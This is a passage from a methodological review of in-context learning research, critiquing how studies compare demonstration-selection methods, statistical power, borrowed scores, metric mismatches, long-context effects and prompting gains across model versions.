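| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 | ±6.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | ±4.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 | ±3.5 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.8 | ±5.0 |

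Testing on ten times as many questions barely narrows the interval around the difference between two methods. Changing the template and demonstrations from one group of questions to the next narrows it more and requires no extra calls. Twenty datasets with 50 questions each, and ten templates and draws of demonstrations per dataset, give a narrower interval than five datasets with unlimited calls. These call counts exclude any calls a method uses to choose its demonstrations, and preparing twenty datasets takes more work than preparing five.

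A researcher who follows this design still has to pair the differences by running both methods on the same questions and templates and, where the methods allow it, the same candidate pools. The researcher then calculates one difference per dataset and derives the interval from how much these differences vary across datasets.

The datasets also have to differ from each other. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) warns that test sets that reflect very similar linguistic phenomena may only complicate a comparison. Five collections of film reviews are closer to one dataset than to five, so the formula overstates the precision of a study that counts them separately.

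Even so, small average gains may be undetectable. If the advantage has a 4-point spread across datasets, detecting a true average advantage of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 32 datasets, even with unlimited questions on each. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) pointed out that comparison studies often include too few datasets given how much performance varies between them. A researcher who cannot assemble 32 datasets can make a narrower claim, for instance about sorting short customer messages, where the advantage probably varies less between datasets.

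## Which methods, datasets and code a comparison includes

Adding datasets makes an average more precise, but the average still depends on which datasets and competing methods the researcher chose, and on whose code ran the methods.

### Scores taken from other papers

Rerunning an older method takes work, especially if it needs training, so researchers sometimes copy its score from an earlier paper. *GistScore* (Gupta, Rosenbaum and Elenberg, 2023) did this for the three strongest competing methods. GistScore trains a small model to do the task while compressing each input into a short internal summary, then selects the pool examples whose summaries are closest to that of the test input. It used 8 demonstrations. Two of the competing methods were EPR, the trained retriever of Rubin and colleagues, and CEIL, which builds on EPR to choose demonstrations as a set. Their copied scores used 8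 demonstrations where 8-shot scores were available and 50 on four other datasets. The scores for the third, LLM Retriever, came from its own paper and used 8 demonstrations.

The paper reports an average lead of 5 points over CEIL and 8 points over LLM Retriever. Each lead is between methods run in different set-ups, so it includes any change in the rival method's score between those set-ups. The rival methods may well have benefited from having more demonstrations to learn from. But the template, test questions and scoring code could also have differed, in ways that raised or lowered the rivals' scores, and readers can't tell from the copied numbers whether they did.

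Gupta, Rosenbaum and Elenberg themselves ran the methods that need no training, and beat TopK by up to 21 points. But their best version of GistScore trains on labelled data for the task and TopK does not, which weakens this comparison. For the rivals that also train on such data, they borrowed scores instead of running the methods. The version of GistScore that trains once on a large collection of other tasks is a fairer match for TopK, and it also beat TopK on datasets outside that collection.

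Scores copied from earlier papers can also carry over mistakes. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 77.87% for EPR on NL2Bash, a task of writing shell commands. Another table in the paper lists the same score for EPR on QNLI, and the average printed in the same row as the NL2Bash score, 53.43%, is correct only if the NL2Bash score was about 55%. Anyone who copied the 77.87% would overstate EPR's NL2Bash score by almost 23 points.

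The GistScore paper also contains a rival that a study of selection methods can easily leave out, which is to skip in-context learning altogether. The small model that the researchers trained for selecting examples can answer the questions directly. On three classification and multiple-choice datasets it beat the language model it was supposed to help, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Accuracy (%) | Small model alone | GPT-Neo with its selections | GPT-Neo with random demonstrations |
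|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (five-way sentiment) | 53.7 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.6 | 82.0 | 41.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6 | 59.9 | 19.0 |

The first column suggests that much of the 37 to 41 point gain from example selection came from the labelled data used to train the selector. A table with only the last two columns would leave this out. On harder tasks, the small model could not replace a stronger one. For instance, it solved none of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while Zephyr, a stronger model, solved 39% with its selections.

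### Six algorithms on five datasets

Shu and Du ran all the experiments themselves instead of borrowing scores from other papers. They used one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with 4, 8, 10 and 20 demonstrations. Three of their datasets have two possible answers. These are QNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other two are multiple-choice, with five options in CommonsenseQA and four in SWAG, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a scene.

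They tested TopK and a random baseline with a toolkit called OpenICL, and two trained retrievers, LLM Retriever and UPRISE. Another entry was CBDS, the concept-based method that appeared as ITM among the template experiments. The remaining two, RD-direct and RD-channel, take their name from the paper *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. These are the averages over the four shot counts:

| Average accuracy (%) | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | SWAG |
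|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBDS | 69.8 | 52.8 | 88.0 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| RD-direct | 37.4 | 35.0 | 86.5 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RD-channel | 44.3 | 44.6 | 83.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| LLM Retriever | 75.6 | 72.4 | 93.7 | 52.4 | 64.9 |
| UPRISE | 75.5 | 81.7 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| TopK | 64.6 | 73.4 | 92.5 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Random | 61.0 | 48.9 | 89.7 | 27.9 | 31.0 |

The full table has 20 columns, one for each combination of dataset and shot count. UPRISE scored highest in 12 of them and CBDS in three. Shu and Du pointed out that algorithms differed by up to 45 points on the same dataset and that adding demonstrations had uneven effects. They put the most emphasis on algorithms that did worse than random selection, which happened in 25 of the 120 comparisons with the random baseline.

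Of those 25 cases, 21 belong to the two RD entries, and RD is not a selection algorithm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied why demonstrations help. They tested six language models on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations drawn uniformly at random from the training data, then replaced the correct labels in the prompt with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so they concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

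Shu and Du used the version with correct labels. If they kept the sampling rule, RD-direct is random selection, and their table contains the same selection rule twice. The two rows differ by 14.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 25.6 points on SWAG. These gaps would then be a rough measure of how much code, template and scoring can change the results in this study when the selection rule stays the same.

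#### Scores below guessing

RD-direct scored between 34.0% and 40.6% on MRPC. Random guessing would score 50%, and always answering "paraphrase" would score 68.4%, because 279 of the 408 validation pairs are paraphrases. A model has to be systematically wrong to score 34% on this task.

A likelier explanation is that the number is not an accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues report accuracy for multiple-choice tasks but macro-F1 for classification. Macro-F1 computes an F1 score for each class and averages them. For one class,

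F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct uses of the label, FP the wrong uses and FN the cases where the label was due and the model gave another. A model that always answers "paraphrase" on the validation pairs has TP = 279, FP = 129 and FN = 0, for an F1 of 81.2%. Its F1 for "not a paraphrase" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 40.6%. RD-direct's score was 40.6% with both 4 and 8 demonstrations. QNLI has about equal numbers of each label, so a model that always gives the same answer there has a macro-F1 of about 33.3%, and RD-direct scored 33.6% to 35.9%.

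Shu and Du say they measured accuracy, and their paper does not mention macro-F1. But the match is close enough that the RD rows probably come from a model that kept repeating one label, and were scored with a different metric from the rows around them. This probably explains much of the 45-point gap between algorithms, which is the difference between CBDS and RD-direct on MRPC.

#### Different code for different rows

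CBDS and the two RD entries ran on shared inference code from an earlier project, MetaICL, and LLM Retriever used constrained decoding, which limits the model to the permitted answers. Response times also suggest that the entries ran on several different programs. With 10 demonstrations, the model took about 1.1 seconds to answer one MRPC question for OpenICL's random baseline, 1.8 for the MetaICL entries, 3.7 for UPRISE and 12.8 for LLM Retriever.

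Constrained decoding prevents a model from losing points for a badly formed answer. LLM Retriever's scores were the steadiest in the table, varying by at most 3.2 points across shot counts on any dataset, while CBDS ranged from 57.3% to 80.8% on MRPC. The steadiness may come from good selection or from constrained decoding, and the experiment can't separate them. Shu and Du (2025) published a short version of the study as an AAAI student abstract, with the same accuracy table but without the remarks on inference code and constrained decoding.

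*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) tested random demonstrations on CommonsenseQA with Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the model Shu and Du used. Accuracy was 71.2% with four demonstrations and 62.8% with none. Shu and Du's random baseline scored 26.7% with four, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and their best entry, UPRISE, averaged 63.8%. All of their results on this dataset are therefore below what random examples achieved in the other paper, and the differences between methods may reflect how well each program got answers out of the model.

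#### What can be kept

Comparisons within one program are still useful. TopK and the random baseline both ran on OpenICL, and TopK won in all 20 columns. Its average lead was 24.5 points on QNLI and 3 to 8 points on the other datasets. This supports TopK for that toolkit and model, but less strongly on the two multiple-choice datasets, where both methods scored low. RD-channel beat RD-direct in 14 columns, but 12 of those were from three of the five datasets.

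The claim that some selection algorithms fail to beat random choice has much less support without the RD entries. In the four remaining cases, CBDS scored below random choice three times, most clearly on SST-2 with 20 demonstrations (73.2% against 91.7%), and UPRISE did so once, by 0.4 points. The ranking across programs, including the lead of the trained retrievers, is not reliable.

### When similar questions have similar answers

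Even with identical code, the choice of datasets can decide which family of methods wins. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning*, compared TopK with random selection on eight datasets, using 8 demonstrations and the small, older model GPT-2 XL. They also took a majority vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without using the language model, as Liu, Shen and colleagues had done on film reviews:

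| Dataset (number of answers) | Majority vote (%) | Random (%) | TopK (%) | TopK's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 60.9 | 32.7 | 88.9 | +56.2 |
| TREC (6) | 51.6 | 18.3 | 40.8 | +22.5 |
| SNLI (3) | 52.1 | 43.4 | 57.5 | +14.1 |
| SST-5 (5) | 41.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 | +11.4 |
| SST-2 (2) | 85.3 | 77.2 | 83.9 | +6.7 |
| QNLI (2) | 58.0 | 53.1 | 59.7 | +6.6 |
| MNLI (3) | 34.4 | 41.2 | 45.7 | +4.6 |
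| CommonsenseQA (5) | 19.6 | 52.9 | 51.5 | −1.4 |

TopK gained most where the vote among neighbours' labels did much better than guessing. On AG News, articles with similar wording usually belong to the same topic, so the neighbours' labels usually match the correct one. On CommonsenseQA, two questions about similar objects have unrelated right answers, and the vote scored 19.6%, the same as guessing. Across the eight datasets, the Spearman correlation between TopK's gain and the vote's lead over guessing is 0.83.

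Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping label words such as "positive" and "negative" in the prompt. Accuracy dropped, and it dropped further when more of the demonstrations shared the test question's label. Random labels barely mattered in the other experiment because it drew demonstrations at random. The labels in a random set have no connection with the test question, so corrupting them removes little information. Retrieved neighbours, by contrast, often have the right answer as their label, and the model can copy it. The GistScore paper found the same pattern with GPT-Neo, whose accuracy across the paper's classification tasks rose closely in line with the share of demonstrations that had the test question's label.

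Wu and colleagues concluded that TopK does not work well when the set of possible answers is large or unlimited, as in question answering and free text. Later results show that this conclusion is too broad. In GeoQuery, a model turns questions about American geography into database queries, so there is no fixed list of answers. With four demonstrations, Xiao and colleagues measured 62.8% for TopK and 12.5% for random selection. Similar questions in GeoQuery have similar queries, so the examples TopK selects contain most of the required output. The size of the answer set seems to matter less than whether similar inputs have similar outputs.

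### When varied examples help

Xiao and colleagues compared these two methods with two that add variety. Their Div method first thins the pool to 100 examples that differ from one another, then picks the ones closest to the test input. TopK-Div adds examples one at a time and gives equal weight to similarity to the test input and difference from the examples already chosen. They averaged over ten random draws or, for the methods without randomness, ten orders of the demonstrations. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations:

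| Accuracy (%) | Random | TopK | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| GeoQuery (database queries) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that variety helps on harder tasks, but its results suggest that the effect differs by dataset. On GSM8K the four methods are within half a point of each other, which is too small a gap to rank them. On GeoQuery a mixture of similarity and variety wins by 8 points, and methods that give little weight to similarity do very badly. On SQuAD choosing similar examples seems to do harm, since random choice beats both TopK and TopK-Div.

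Runs with fewer demonstrations suggest why. On SQuAD, accuracy rose from 42.3% with no demonstrations to 68.6% with one random example and 76.0% with four. Scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer, and any one example shows how short the answer should be. On GeoQuery, accuracy was 2.6% with one random example and 37.1% with one similar example, because the model needs to see how this database names its rivers and states. If the similar example has the wrong structure, it leaves out something the model needs, so a second, different example helps. TopK-Div's advantage over TopK was also larger on GeoQuery questions that a model trained on the task could not solve unaided (10.6 points) than on those it could (4.4 points).

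Variety matters most when test questions combine parts that never occur together in the pool. The GistScore paper includes such a test on SMCalFlow, a set of calendar requests like the one about a meeting with Jim and his manager. A method that ranked each candidate separately by its word-level match to the request scored 18.6%. Choosing a set of examples that jointly covers the request raised this to 51.4%. On ordinary test questions from the same dataset, choosing a set raised the score by only 4.3 points (65.3% to 69.6%). On COGS, another dataset with its own test of new combinations, it lowered the score by a point. A paper could show a gain of 33 points or none for the same idea, depending on which test it used.

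Xiao and colleagues also suggest that varied examples protect against a mismatch between the pool and the test questions. When they replaced the SST-2 pool with Amazon product reviews, TopK fell from 93.9% to 89.5% and TopK-Div from 92.4% to 89.6%. This erased TopK's 1.5-point lead, but TopK-Div's 0.1-point lead does not show that varied examples are better there.

### What trained retrievers learn

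Training a retriever to learn what each task needs may not avoid the choice between families. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined one such retriever, EPR. A language model had labelled demonstrations as good or bad to train it, and the good ones had outputs much closer to the right answer. The trained EPR had partly learned to predict the answer from the question. The demonstrations it retrieved had outputs closer to the correct output than demonstrations found by word matching or general-purpose embeddings did, especially in classification.

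To test this, the researchers built a cheaper retriever, TTF, by training a small model directly on the task's labels, with no feedback from a language model. They compared the methods on ten datasets with up to 20 demonstrations and GPT-Neo as the language model:

| Average score (%) | Random | TopK by shared words | EPR | TTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classification and multiple-choice datasets | 46.7 | 47.5 | 55.7 | 61.1 |
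| Five generation datasets | 13.6 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 48.8 |

TTF beats EPR by an average of 5.4 points on the first group of datasets and loses by 4.6 on the second. Either group has enough datasets for a paper, so the choice of group could decide which method appears better. The averages also hide exceptions, such as CommonsenseQA, where EPR scored 38.7%, below random selection at 42.3%.

A retriever trained to predict one task's answers transfers poorly to other tasks. When trained on one dataset and used on another, EPR generally did worse than MLSM, a method that combines several levels of text similarity without task training. The loss was greatest in transfers between classification and generation tasks. A comparison should therefore state whether each trained method's training included the test task, because a score on a task used in training is weak evidence of performance on a new one.

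### One dataset in five papers

CommonsenseQA appears in five of these studies, and each ran random selection and TopK on it. TopK here means retrieval by text embeddings, though the embedding models differ:

| Study | Model | Demonstrations | Random (%) | TopK (%) | TopK's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 8 | 52.9 | 51.5 | −1.4 |
| Gupta, Rosenbaum and Elenberg | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 8 | 19.0 | 18.1 | −0.9 |
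| Liu, Wang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | up to 20 | 42.3 | 31.5 | −10.8 |
| Shu and Du | Llama 3, 8 billion | 8 | 28.1 | 37.6 | +9.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | +1.7 |

The two studies with GPT-Neo differ by 23 points on random selection, and in another paper GPT-2 XL beat a far more capable Llama model. GPT-2 XL is not better at everyday reasoning, so the template, the scoring rule and the shot count must account for most of these differences. TopK's gain also changes sign from paper to paper, with TopK ahead in two studies and behind in three.

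The two largest effects, −10.8 and +9.5, come from set-ups in which the model scored well below models of the same size or smaller that others tested on the dataset. Wu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues had the highest baselines for their models and found differences of under two points. The simplest interpretation is that similarity makes little difference on CommonsenseQA, as the majority vote predicts.

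### Methods that need a list of answers

Researchers often test on classification because many of their methods work nowhere else. Wu and colleagues' own method, MDL, retrieves 30 similar examples, tries ten random arrangements of eight of them, and keeps the arrangement c with the lowest value of

−Σᵢ p(yᵢ | c, x) log₂ p(yᵢ | c, x)

where x is the test input and the sum runs over every possible label yᵢ. A low value means the model is confident in one label. The formula needs a complete list of labels and the model's probability for each, so it cannot be used to choose examples for writing a summary or a program, or with a service that returns only text.

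Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, tabulated such limits for 33 methods that work on the prompt or the model's output. They count a method as general if it is not restricted to classification or another particular format:

| Family | Methods | General | Need no outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting demonstrations | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Ordering demonstrations | 6 | 1 | 6 |
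| Calibrating the output | 11 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the five general selection methods, including TopK, need a pool of labelled examples. The only general ordering method, *OptiSeq*, tries every order, so eight demonstrations would take about 40,000 model runs per question.

Whoever draws up such a table also chooses its columns. Saglam and Kalogerias drew up this one to introduce their own method, which adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt inside the model and meets every criterion. Their criteria allow access to the model's output probabilities and to the representations of the input words. Users of a commercial model's public interface usually can't change those representations, so a column for "works through a text-only interface" would have ruled out their method and kept TopK.

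Their experiments show how these limits narrow a comparison. They used ICLEval, a benchmark of 2,040 items in 12 tasks that replaces factual content with random strings, so that a model must learn from the demonstrations instead of recalling facts. About three-quarters of the items require free text, which none of the three rival methods could handle. Two could run on only 400 items and the third on 520. On those items, the new method matched or beat the rivals with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. With Gemma 2 2B, a rival that processes each demonstration separately scored 85% on one task where the new method scored 7%.

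The benchmark also excluded all example-selection methods. It has no shared pool of examples to select from, and Saglam and Kalogerias argue that similarity would be useless among random strings. That is probably true of similarity in meaning, but they did not test whether demonstrations of similar length or structure would help. The benchmark cleanly measures one kind of learning from examples, but it cannot rank selection methods for ordinary sentences.

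### What a small comparison can establish

A comparison on five datasets and one model is enough to refute a general claim. Xiao and colleagues found that random selection beat TopK on SQuAD by 0.3 to 2.4 points with all three of their main models, at both four and eight demonstrations. Since both methods used the same code, template and scoring, this is good evidence that TopK does not always beat random selection, but it would not support a claim that random selection is better for reading tasks in general.

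A study that has to use several programs can include a random baseline in each one and report each method's gain over its own baseline. If R is random selection and c₁ and c₂ are the two set-ups, the researcher compares

S(A, c₁) − S(R, c₁) with S(B, c₂) − S(R, c₂)

Comparing each method with a baseline from the same set-up removes anything that raises or lowers all scores in that set-up by the same amount. Shu and Du's table allows this for two methods, CBDS and TopK, which score about the same on the multiple-choice datasets, with 34.1% and 35.4% on CommonsenseQA and 36.6% and 36.0% on SWAG. TopK beats the OpenICL random baseline by 7.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 points on SWAG. CBDS also scores higher than that baseline on both datasets, but it shares its inference code with RD-direct, the closest thing it has to a random baseline, and trails RD-direct by 8.3 and 20 points.

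The correction is incomplete, because a set-up can favour one method over another as well as shift all the scores. It also fails when scores are close to guessing, because good and bad demonstrations then score about the same. Researchers can catch this before comparing any methods by adding three easily obtained reference rows: the score for always giving the most common answer, the score with no demonstrations, and a published score for the same model and dataset. The first would have revealed the problem with the RD scores on MRPC, and the other two would have revealed the low scores on CommonsenseQA.

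When a study uses few datasets, it helps to choose ones on which the families of methods should behave differently. For TopK, these could be one dataset where the neighbours' majority vote is far better than guessing, one where it is no better, and one such as GeoQuery where the output is structured text. Computing the vote requires no calls to the language model, so the researcher can write down a prediction for each dataset before running the model. If TopK's gain is large on the first, absent on the second and large on the third, the study supports an explanation that others can check on their own data.

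## How results change with model size, model generation and context length

A new model can change which method wins even if the code, the template and the datasets stay the same. Models differ in context length (how much text they can read at once) and in what they learned in training. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens, enough for about 74 examples from Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, can read two million, enough to fit all 10,003 of the collection's training queries seven times over. A rule for picking the best 74 examples is much less useful when all 10,003 fit. Similarly, asking a model to think step by step adds little if it has already learned in training to work through a problem before answering.

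### Four selection strategies against random choice

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), from KAIST and Google DeepMind, tests whether choosing demonstrations still improves results in long prompts. The May 2025 version covers 18 datasets: six for translation, three for summarisation, four for reasoning and five for classification. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

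The researchers compared random choice with four strategies, using 64 demonstrations in each prompt. "Relevance" is TopK. "Diversity" sorts the pool into 64 clusters of similar examples and takes the example nearest the centre of each cluster. "Curriculum" orders examples from easy to hard, and "hard" uses only difficult ones. A Gemini model rated the difficulty.

They ran a t-test for every combination of model, strategy and dataset, 3 × 4 × 18 = 216 in all. Selection was significantly better than random choice in 18 of them. If the methods were all equally good, 216 tests at the 5% level would still find about 10.8 differences. Half of those false alarms would favour random choice, which leaves 5.4 in favour of selection. (If the researchers used a one-sided test, all 10.8 would favour selection.) So 18 is more than chance would give, but the excess comes from one kind of task:

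| Task | Runs per combination | Tests | Significant gains | Gains expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3 | 72 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 36 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 48 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Classification | 10 | 60 | 13 | 1.5 |
| All | | 216 | 18 | 5.4 |

In classification, 13 significant gains in 60 tests are hard to attribute to luck, even though all four strategies were compared with the same random baseline, and a baseline that happened to score low would help all of them. Diversity won six of its 15 tests and relevance won three.

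The other rows are weaker evidence than they look. With three runs on each side, a t-test finds a significant difference only if the averages differ by more than about 2.3 standard deviations of a single run, while with ten runs a difference of 0.9 is enough. Of the 18 significant gains, 16 came from the half of the tests that had ten runs. A real but modest gain in translation would probably have gone unnoticed, so the lack of significant results there does not prove that the methods are equal.

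The gains from selection appear small. Across the 15 datasets the researchers list for Gemini 1.5 Pro, random choice averaged 57.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best strategy for each dataset averaged 58.6. Because the second figure takes the best of four strategies on every dataset, a user who chose one strategy in advance would gain less than 1.2 points on average. The gain can be larger on individual datasets. On DialogRE, which asks how the people in a conversation are related, the best strategy scored 70.9 and random choice scored 66.1.

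### Why the advantage shrinks as prompts grow

The researchers explain their result by coverage. They embedded every example and measured the volume of the smallest convex shape enclosing the 64 demonstrations. In almost all tasks, this was more than 80% of the volume enclosing the whole dataset, whichever method picked the examples. If any 64 examples cover most of the dataset, choosing them carefully can't improve results much.

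This is plausible but loosely measured. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and 64 points enclose no volume in such a space. The researchers must therefore have compressed the embeddings first, and the figure depends on how they did it. Examples can also cover the range of the data without there being a useful one near each question. With 64 demonstrations and 77 possible labels, a Banking77 prompt leaves out at least 13 labels, which may be one reason why selection still helped in classification.

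The same study found that selecting examples by similarity did particularly well when there were few demonstrations, and that the gap closed as the prompt grew. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) had measured this on Banking77 with older models, mainly versions of Llama 2. Examples retrieved by shared words beat random ones by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

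Much of this happens because long random prompts include useful neighbours by chance. Suppose that only the ten training queries closest to a customer's question help the model. A random prompt of 64 examples from the pool of 10,003 then has a 6% chance of containing at least one of those ten, while a random prompt of 1,500 has an 80% chance. This cannot explain why random choice did so well with only 64 demonstrations, where the models probably did not need close neighbours.

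A method's lead can still matter after it shrinks. For the version of Llama 2 with the longest context, Bertsch and colleagues report best scores of 88.1% with random examples and 94.0% with retrieved ones. Retrieval's lead was only about six points, but it cut the errors by about half.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, used one of the same models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but viewed selection more favourably. They tried up to 200 demonstrations on four datasets. On three of them, random selection caught up with similarity-based selection as the prompt grew. On TREC with 50 detailed question types, random selection still trailed at 200 demonstrations, although similarity-based selection stopped improving after 50. They propose combining 20 similar examples with a large fixed set, which also lets the model reuse most of its computation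 from one question to the next. The two Google studies mostly agree on the pattern but emphasise different datasets.

Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Example Selection in the Era of Million-Token Models*, planned a wider comparison with short-, long- and extremely long-context models on more than ten tasks. Their abstract describes the design but reports no results, so it does not settle the question.

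Example order also has a different effect in long prompts. In the 18-dataset study, arranging the 64 demonstrations by similarity instead of at random changed the average for each kind of task by less than one point. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy on a set of 151 customer intents by 25.7 points, though grouping hardly mattered in short prompts. An experimenter who reads a sorted data file straight into a long prompt could therefore lower accuracy far more than a poor selection rule would.

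The KAIST and DeepMind researchers concluded that finding enough examples had become more important than choosing among them. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new examples per task, kept the better half and added them to the real ones. This raised the model's average on the 15 datasets from 57.4 to 60.1, more than the best selection strategy achieved. But performance generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window.

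### Gradient matching

Another group has reported clear gains from selection in long prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, start from the idea that good demonstrations resemble good training data. They take a small model and train a short run of artificial embeddings, placed before the question, on all the labelled examples. The researchers record every example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes those embeddings, before training and after each of ten passes through the data. If G(S) is the average gradient over a set S, they look for the set D of n demonstrations that minimises

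‖G(all examples) − G(D)‖

They build D one example at a time and then try swaps. The result is one fixed set for the whole task, which they pass on to much larger models. These are the average gains over random choice on nine datasets, with up to 128 demonstrations:

| Gain over random choice (points) | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | +4.8 | +4.9 |
| Best of five random sets | +1.6 | +1.4 |
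| One example from each cluster | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Concept-based selection | −3.0 | −11.5 |

Gradient matching also beats the best of five random sets by more than three points. The method in the last row appeared earlier as ITM and CBDS. It scores each example separately, and on two datasets the mix of labels in its prompts was far from that of the test questions.

Much of the gain from gradient matching comes from one dataset, MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Gradient matching beat random choice there by 14.5 points on Llama and 19.1 on Qwen. Without MNLI, the average gains are 3.6 and 3.1 points. The size of the Qwen lead is uncertain because the paper reports random choice's MNLI score as 58.2% in one table and 61.6% in another. With 1,024 demonstrations instead of 128, the gain on MNLI fell to 3.9 points. Both methods scored lower, and gradient matching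 dropped from 77.3% to 58.9%. On two tasks that involve turning requests into formal code, the gain with 1,024 demonstrations was under 0.2 points.

The same demonstrations raised the scores of five commercial models by 1.3 to 2.3 points. GLM-4-flash gained 2.3 points, which was about the standard deviation between random draws. For the other four models, the gain was several times the standard deviation.

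These findings are easier to reconcile with the 18-dataset study than the two abstracts suggest. Picking one example per cluster is nearly the same as that study's diversity strategy, and it gained little here too. Gradient matching uses far more information because it learns from the whole labelled set. Llama 3 70B is also not a long-context model. It reads at most 8,192 tokens, so some demonstrations had to be left out to fit. The evidence supports only the conclusion that simple rules for similarity, variety and difficulty add little at 64 demonstrations or more. A trained method may still add a few points, and the next section covers what it requires.

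### Model size

Model size does not reliably predict whether demonstrations help. *GRAD* (2025), which trains a model to write demonstrations for each question, found that small models often did better without them, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained clearly when the questions resembled the training data. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that larger models are especially sensitive to irrelevant examples, but its smallest model, with one billion parameters, also did badly when given many examples. With eight demonstrations, that model scored within 0.03 of its result without any on all four tasks. With 128, its score on one task fell from 0.687 to 0.182. A method that fills the prompt with examples could therefore do well on one size of model and badly on another.

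### Five prompting techniques on older and newer models

Training can change how much a prompt helps, even when the prompt's length stays the same. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, partly replicated a study of code-writing prompts on three pairs of older and newer models. The models wrote Python functions from real projects, and the researchers counted how many passed the project's tests. They discarded tasks for which any model failed to return usable code, leaving 195 tasks, and ran each prompt three times.

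They compared a plain request with four techniques: two examples (few-shot), chain-of-thought and two variants of chain-of-thought. The contrastive variant adds correct worked examples and deliberately wrong explanations. The other, adapted from "program of thought", asks the model to express its reasoning in code. The table averages their three runs and gives each technique's gain or loss in percentage points:

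| Model | Plain request (%) | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

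Rudyk and colleagues conclude that gains from prompting techniques shrink in newer GPT models and persist in newer Qwen models, but their results only partly support this. In the GPT models, only the benefit of the two examples shrank, from 4.3 points to 1.2. The contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5, and the other two techniques helped neither model. In the Qwen models, the gains first appear in Qwen2.5, where they amount to about two tasks for few-shot prompting and five for the contrastive prompt. Qwen2 did worse with examples than without them.

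In the Mistral pair, chain-of-thought gained 3.4 points on the older model and lost 1.5 on the newer one. The older model has 7 billion parameters and the newer one about 123 billion, so the change may be due to size, generation or both. The researchers acknowledge that the two changed together.

The differences are also small for a test of 195 tasks. With examples, GPT-3.5 solves about eight more tasks. If it gained nine tasks and lost one, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.02, but if it gained 14 and lost six, the p-value would be 0.12. Repeating each prompt three times does not help much here, because the repeats use the same tasks.

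The strongest reason for caution is that Khojah and colleagues' original study also tested GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised its pass rate from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 1.2 in the replication. The gain from examples supposedly shrank by 3.1 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the two studies' gains for GPT-4o alone differ by 2.7 points. Whatever changed between the studies (the service that ran the model, its settings or the model itself) had almost as much effect as a new model generation.

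### The prompting inversion

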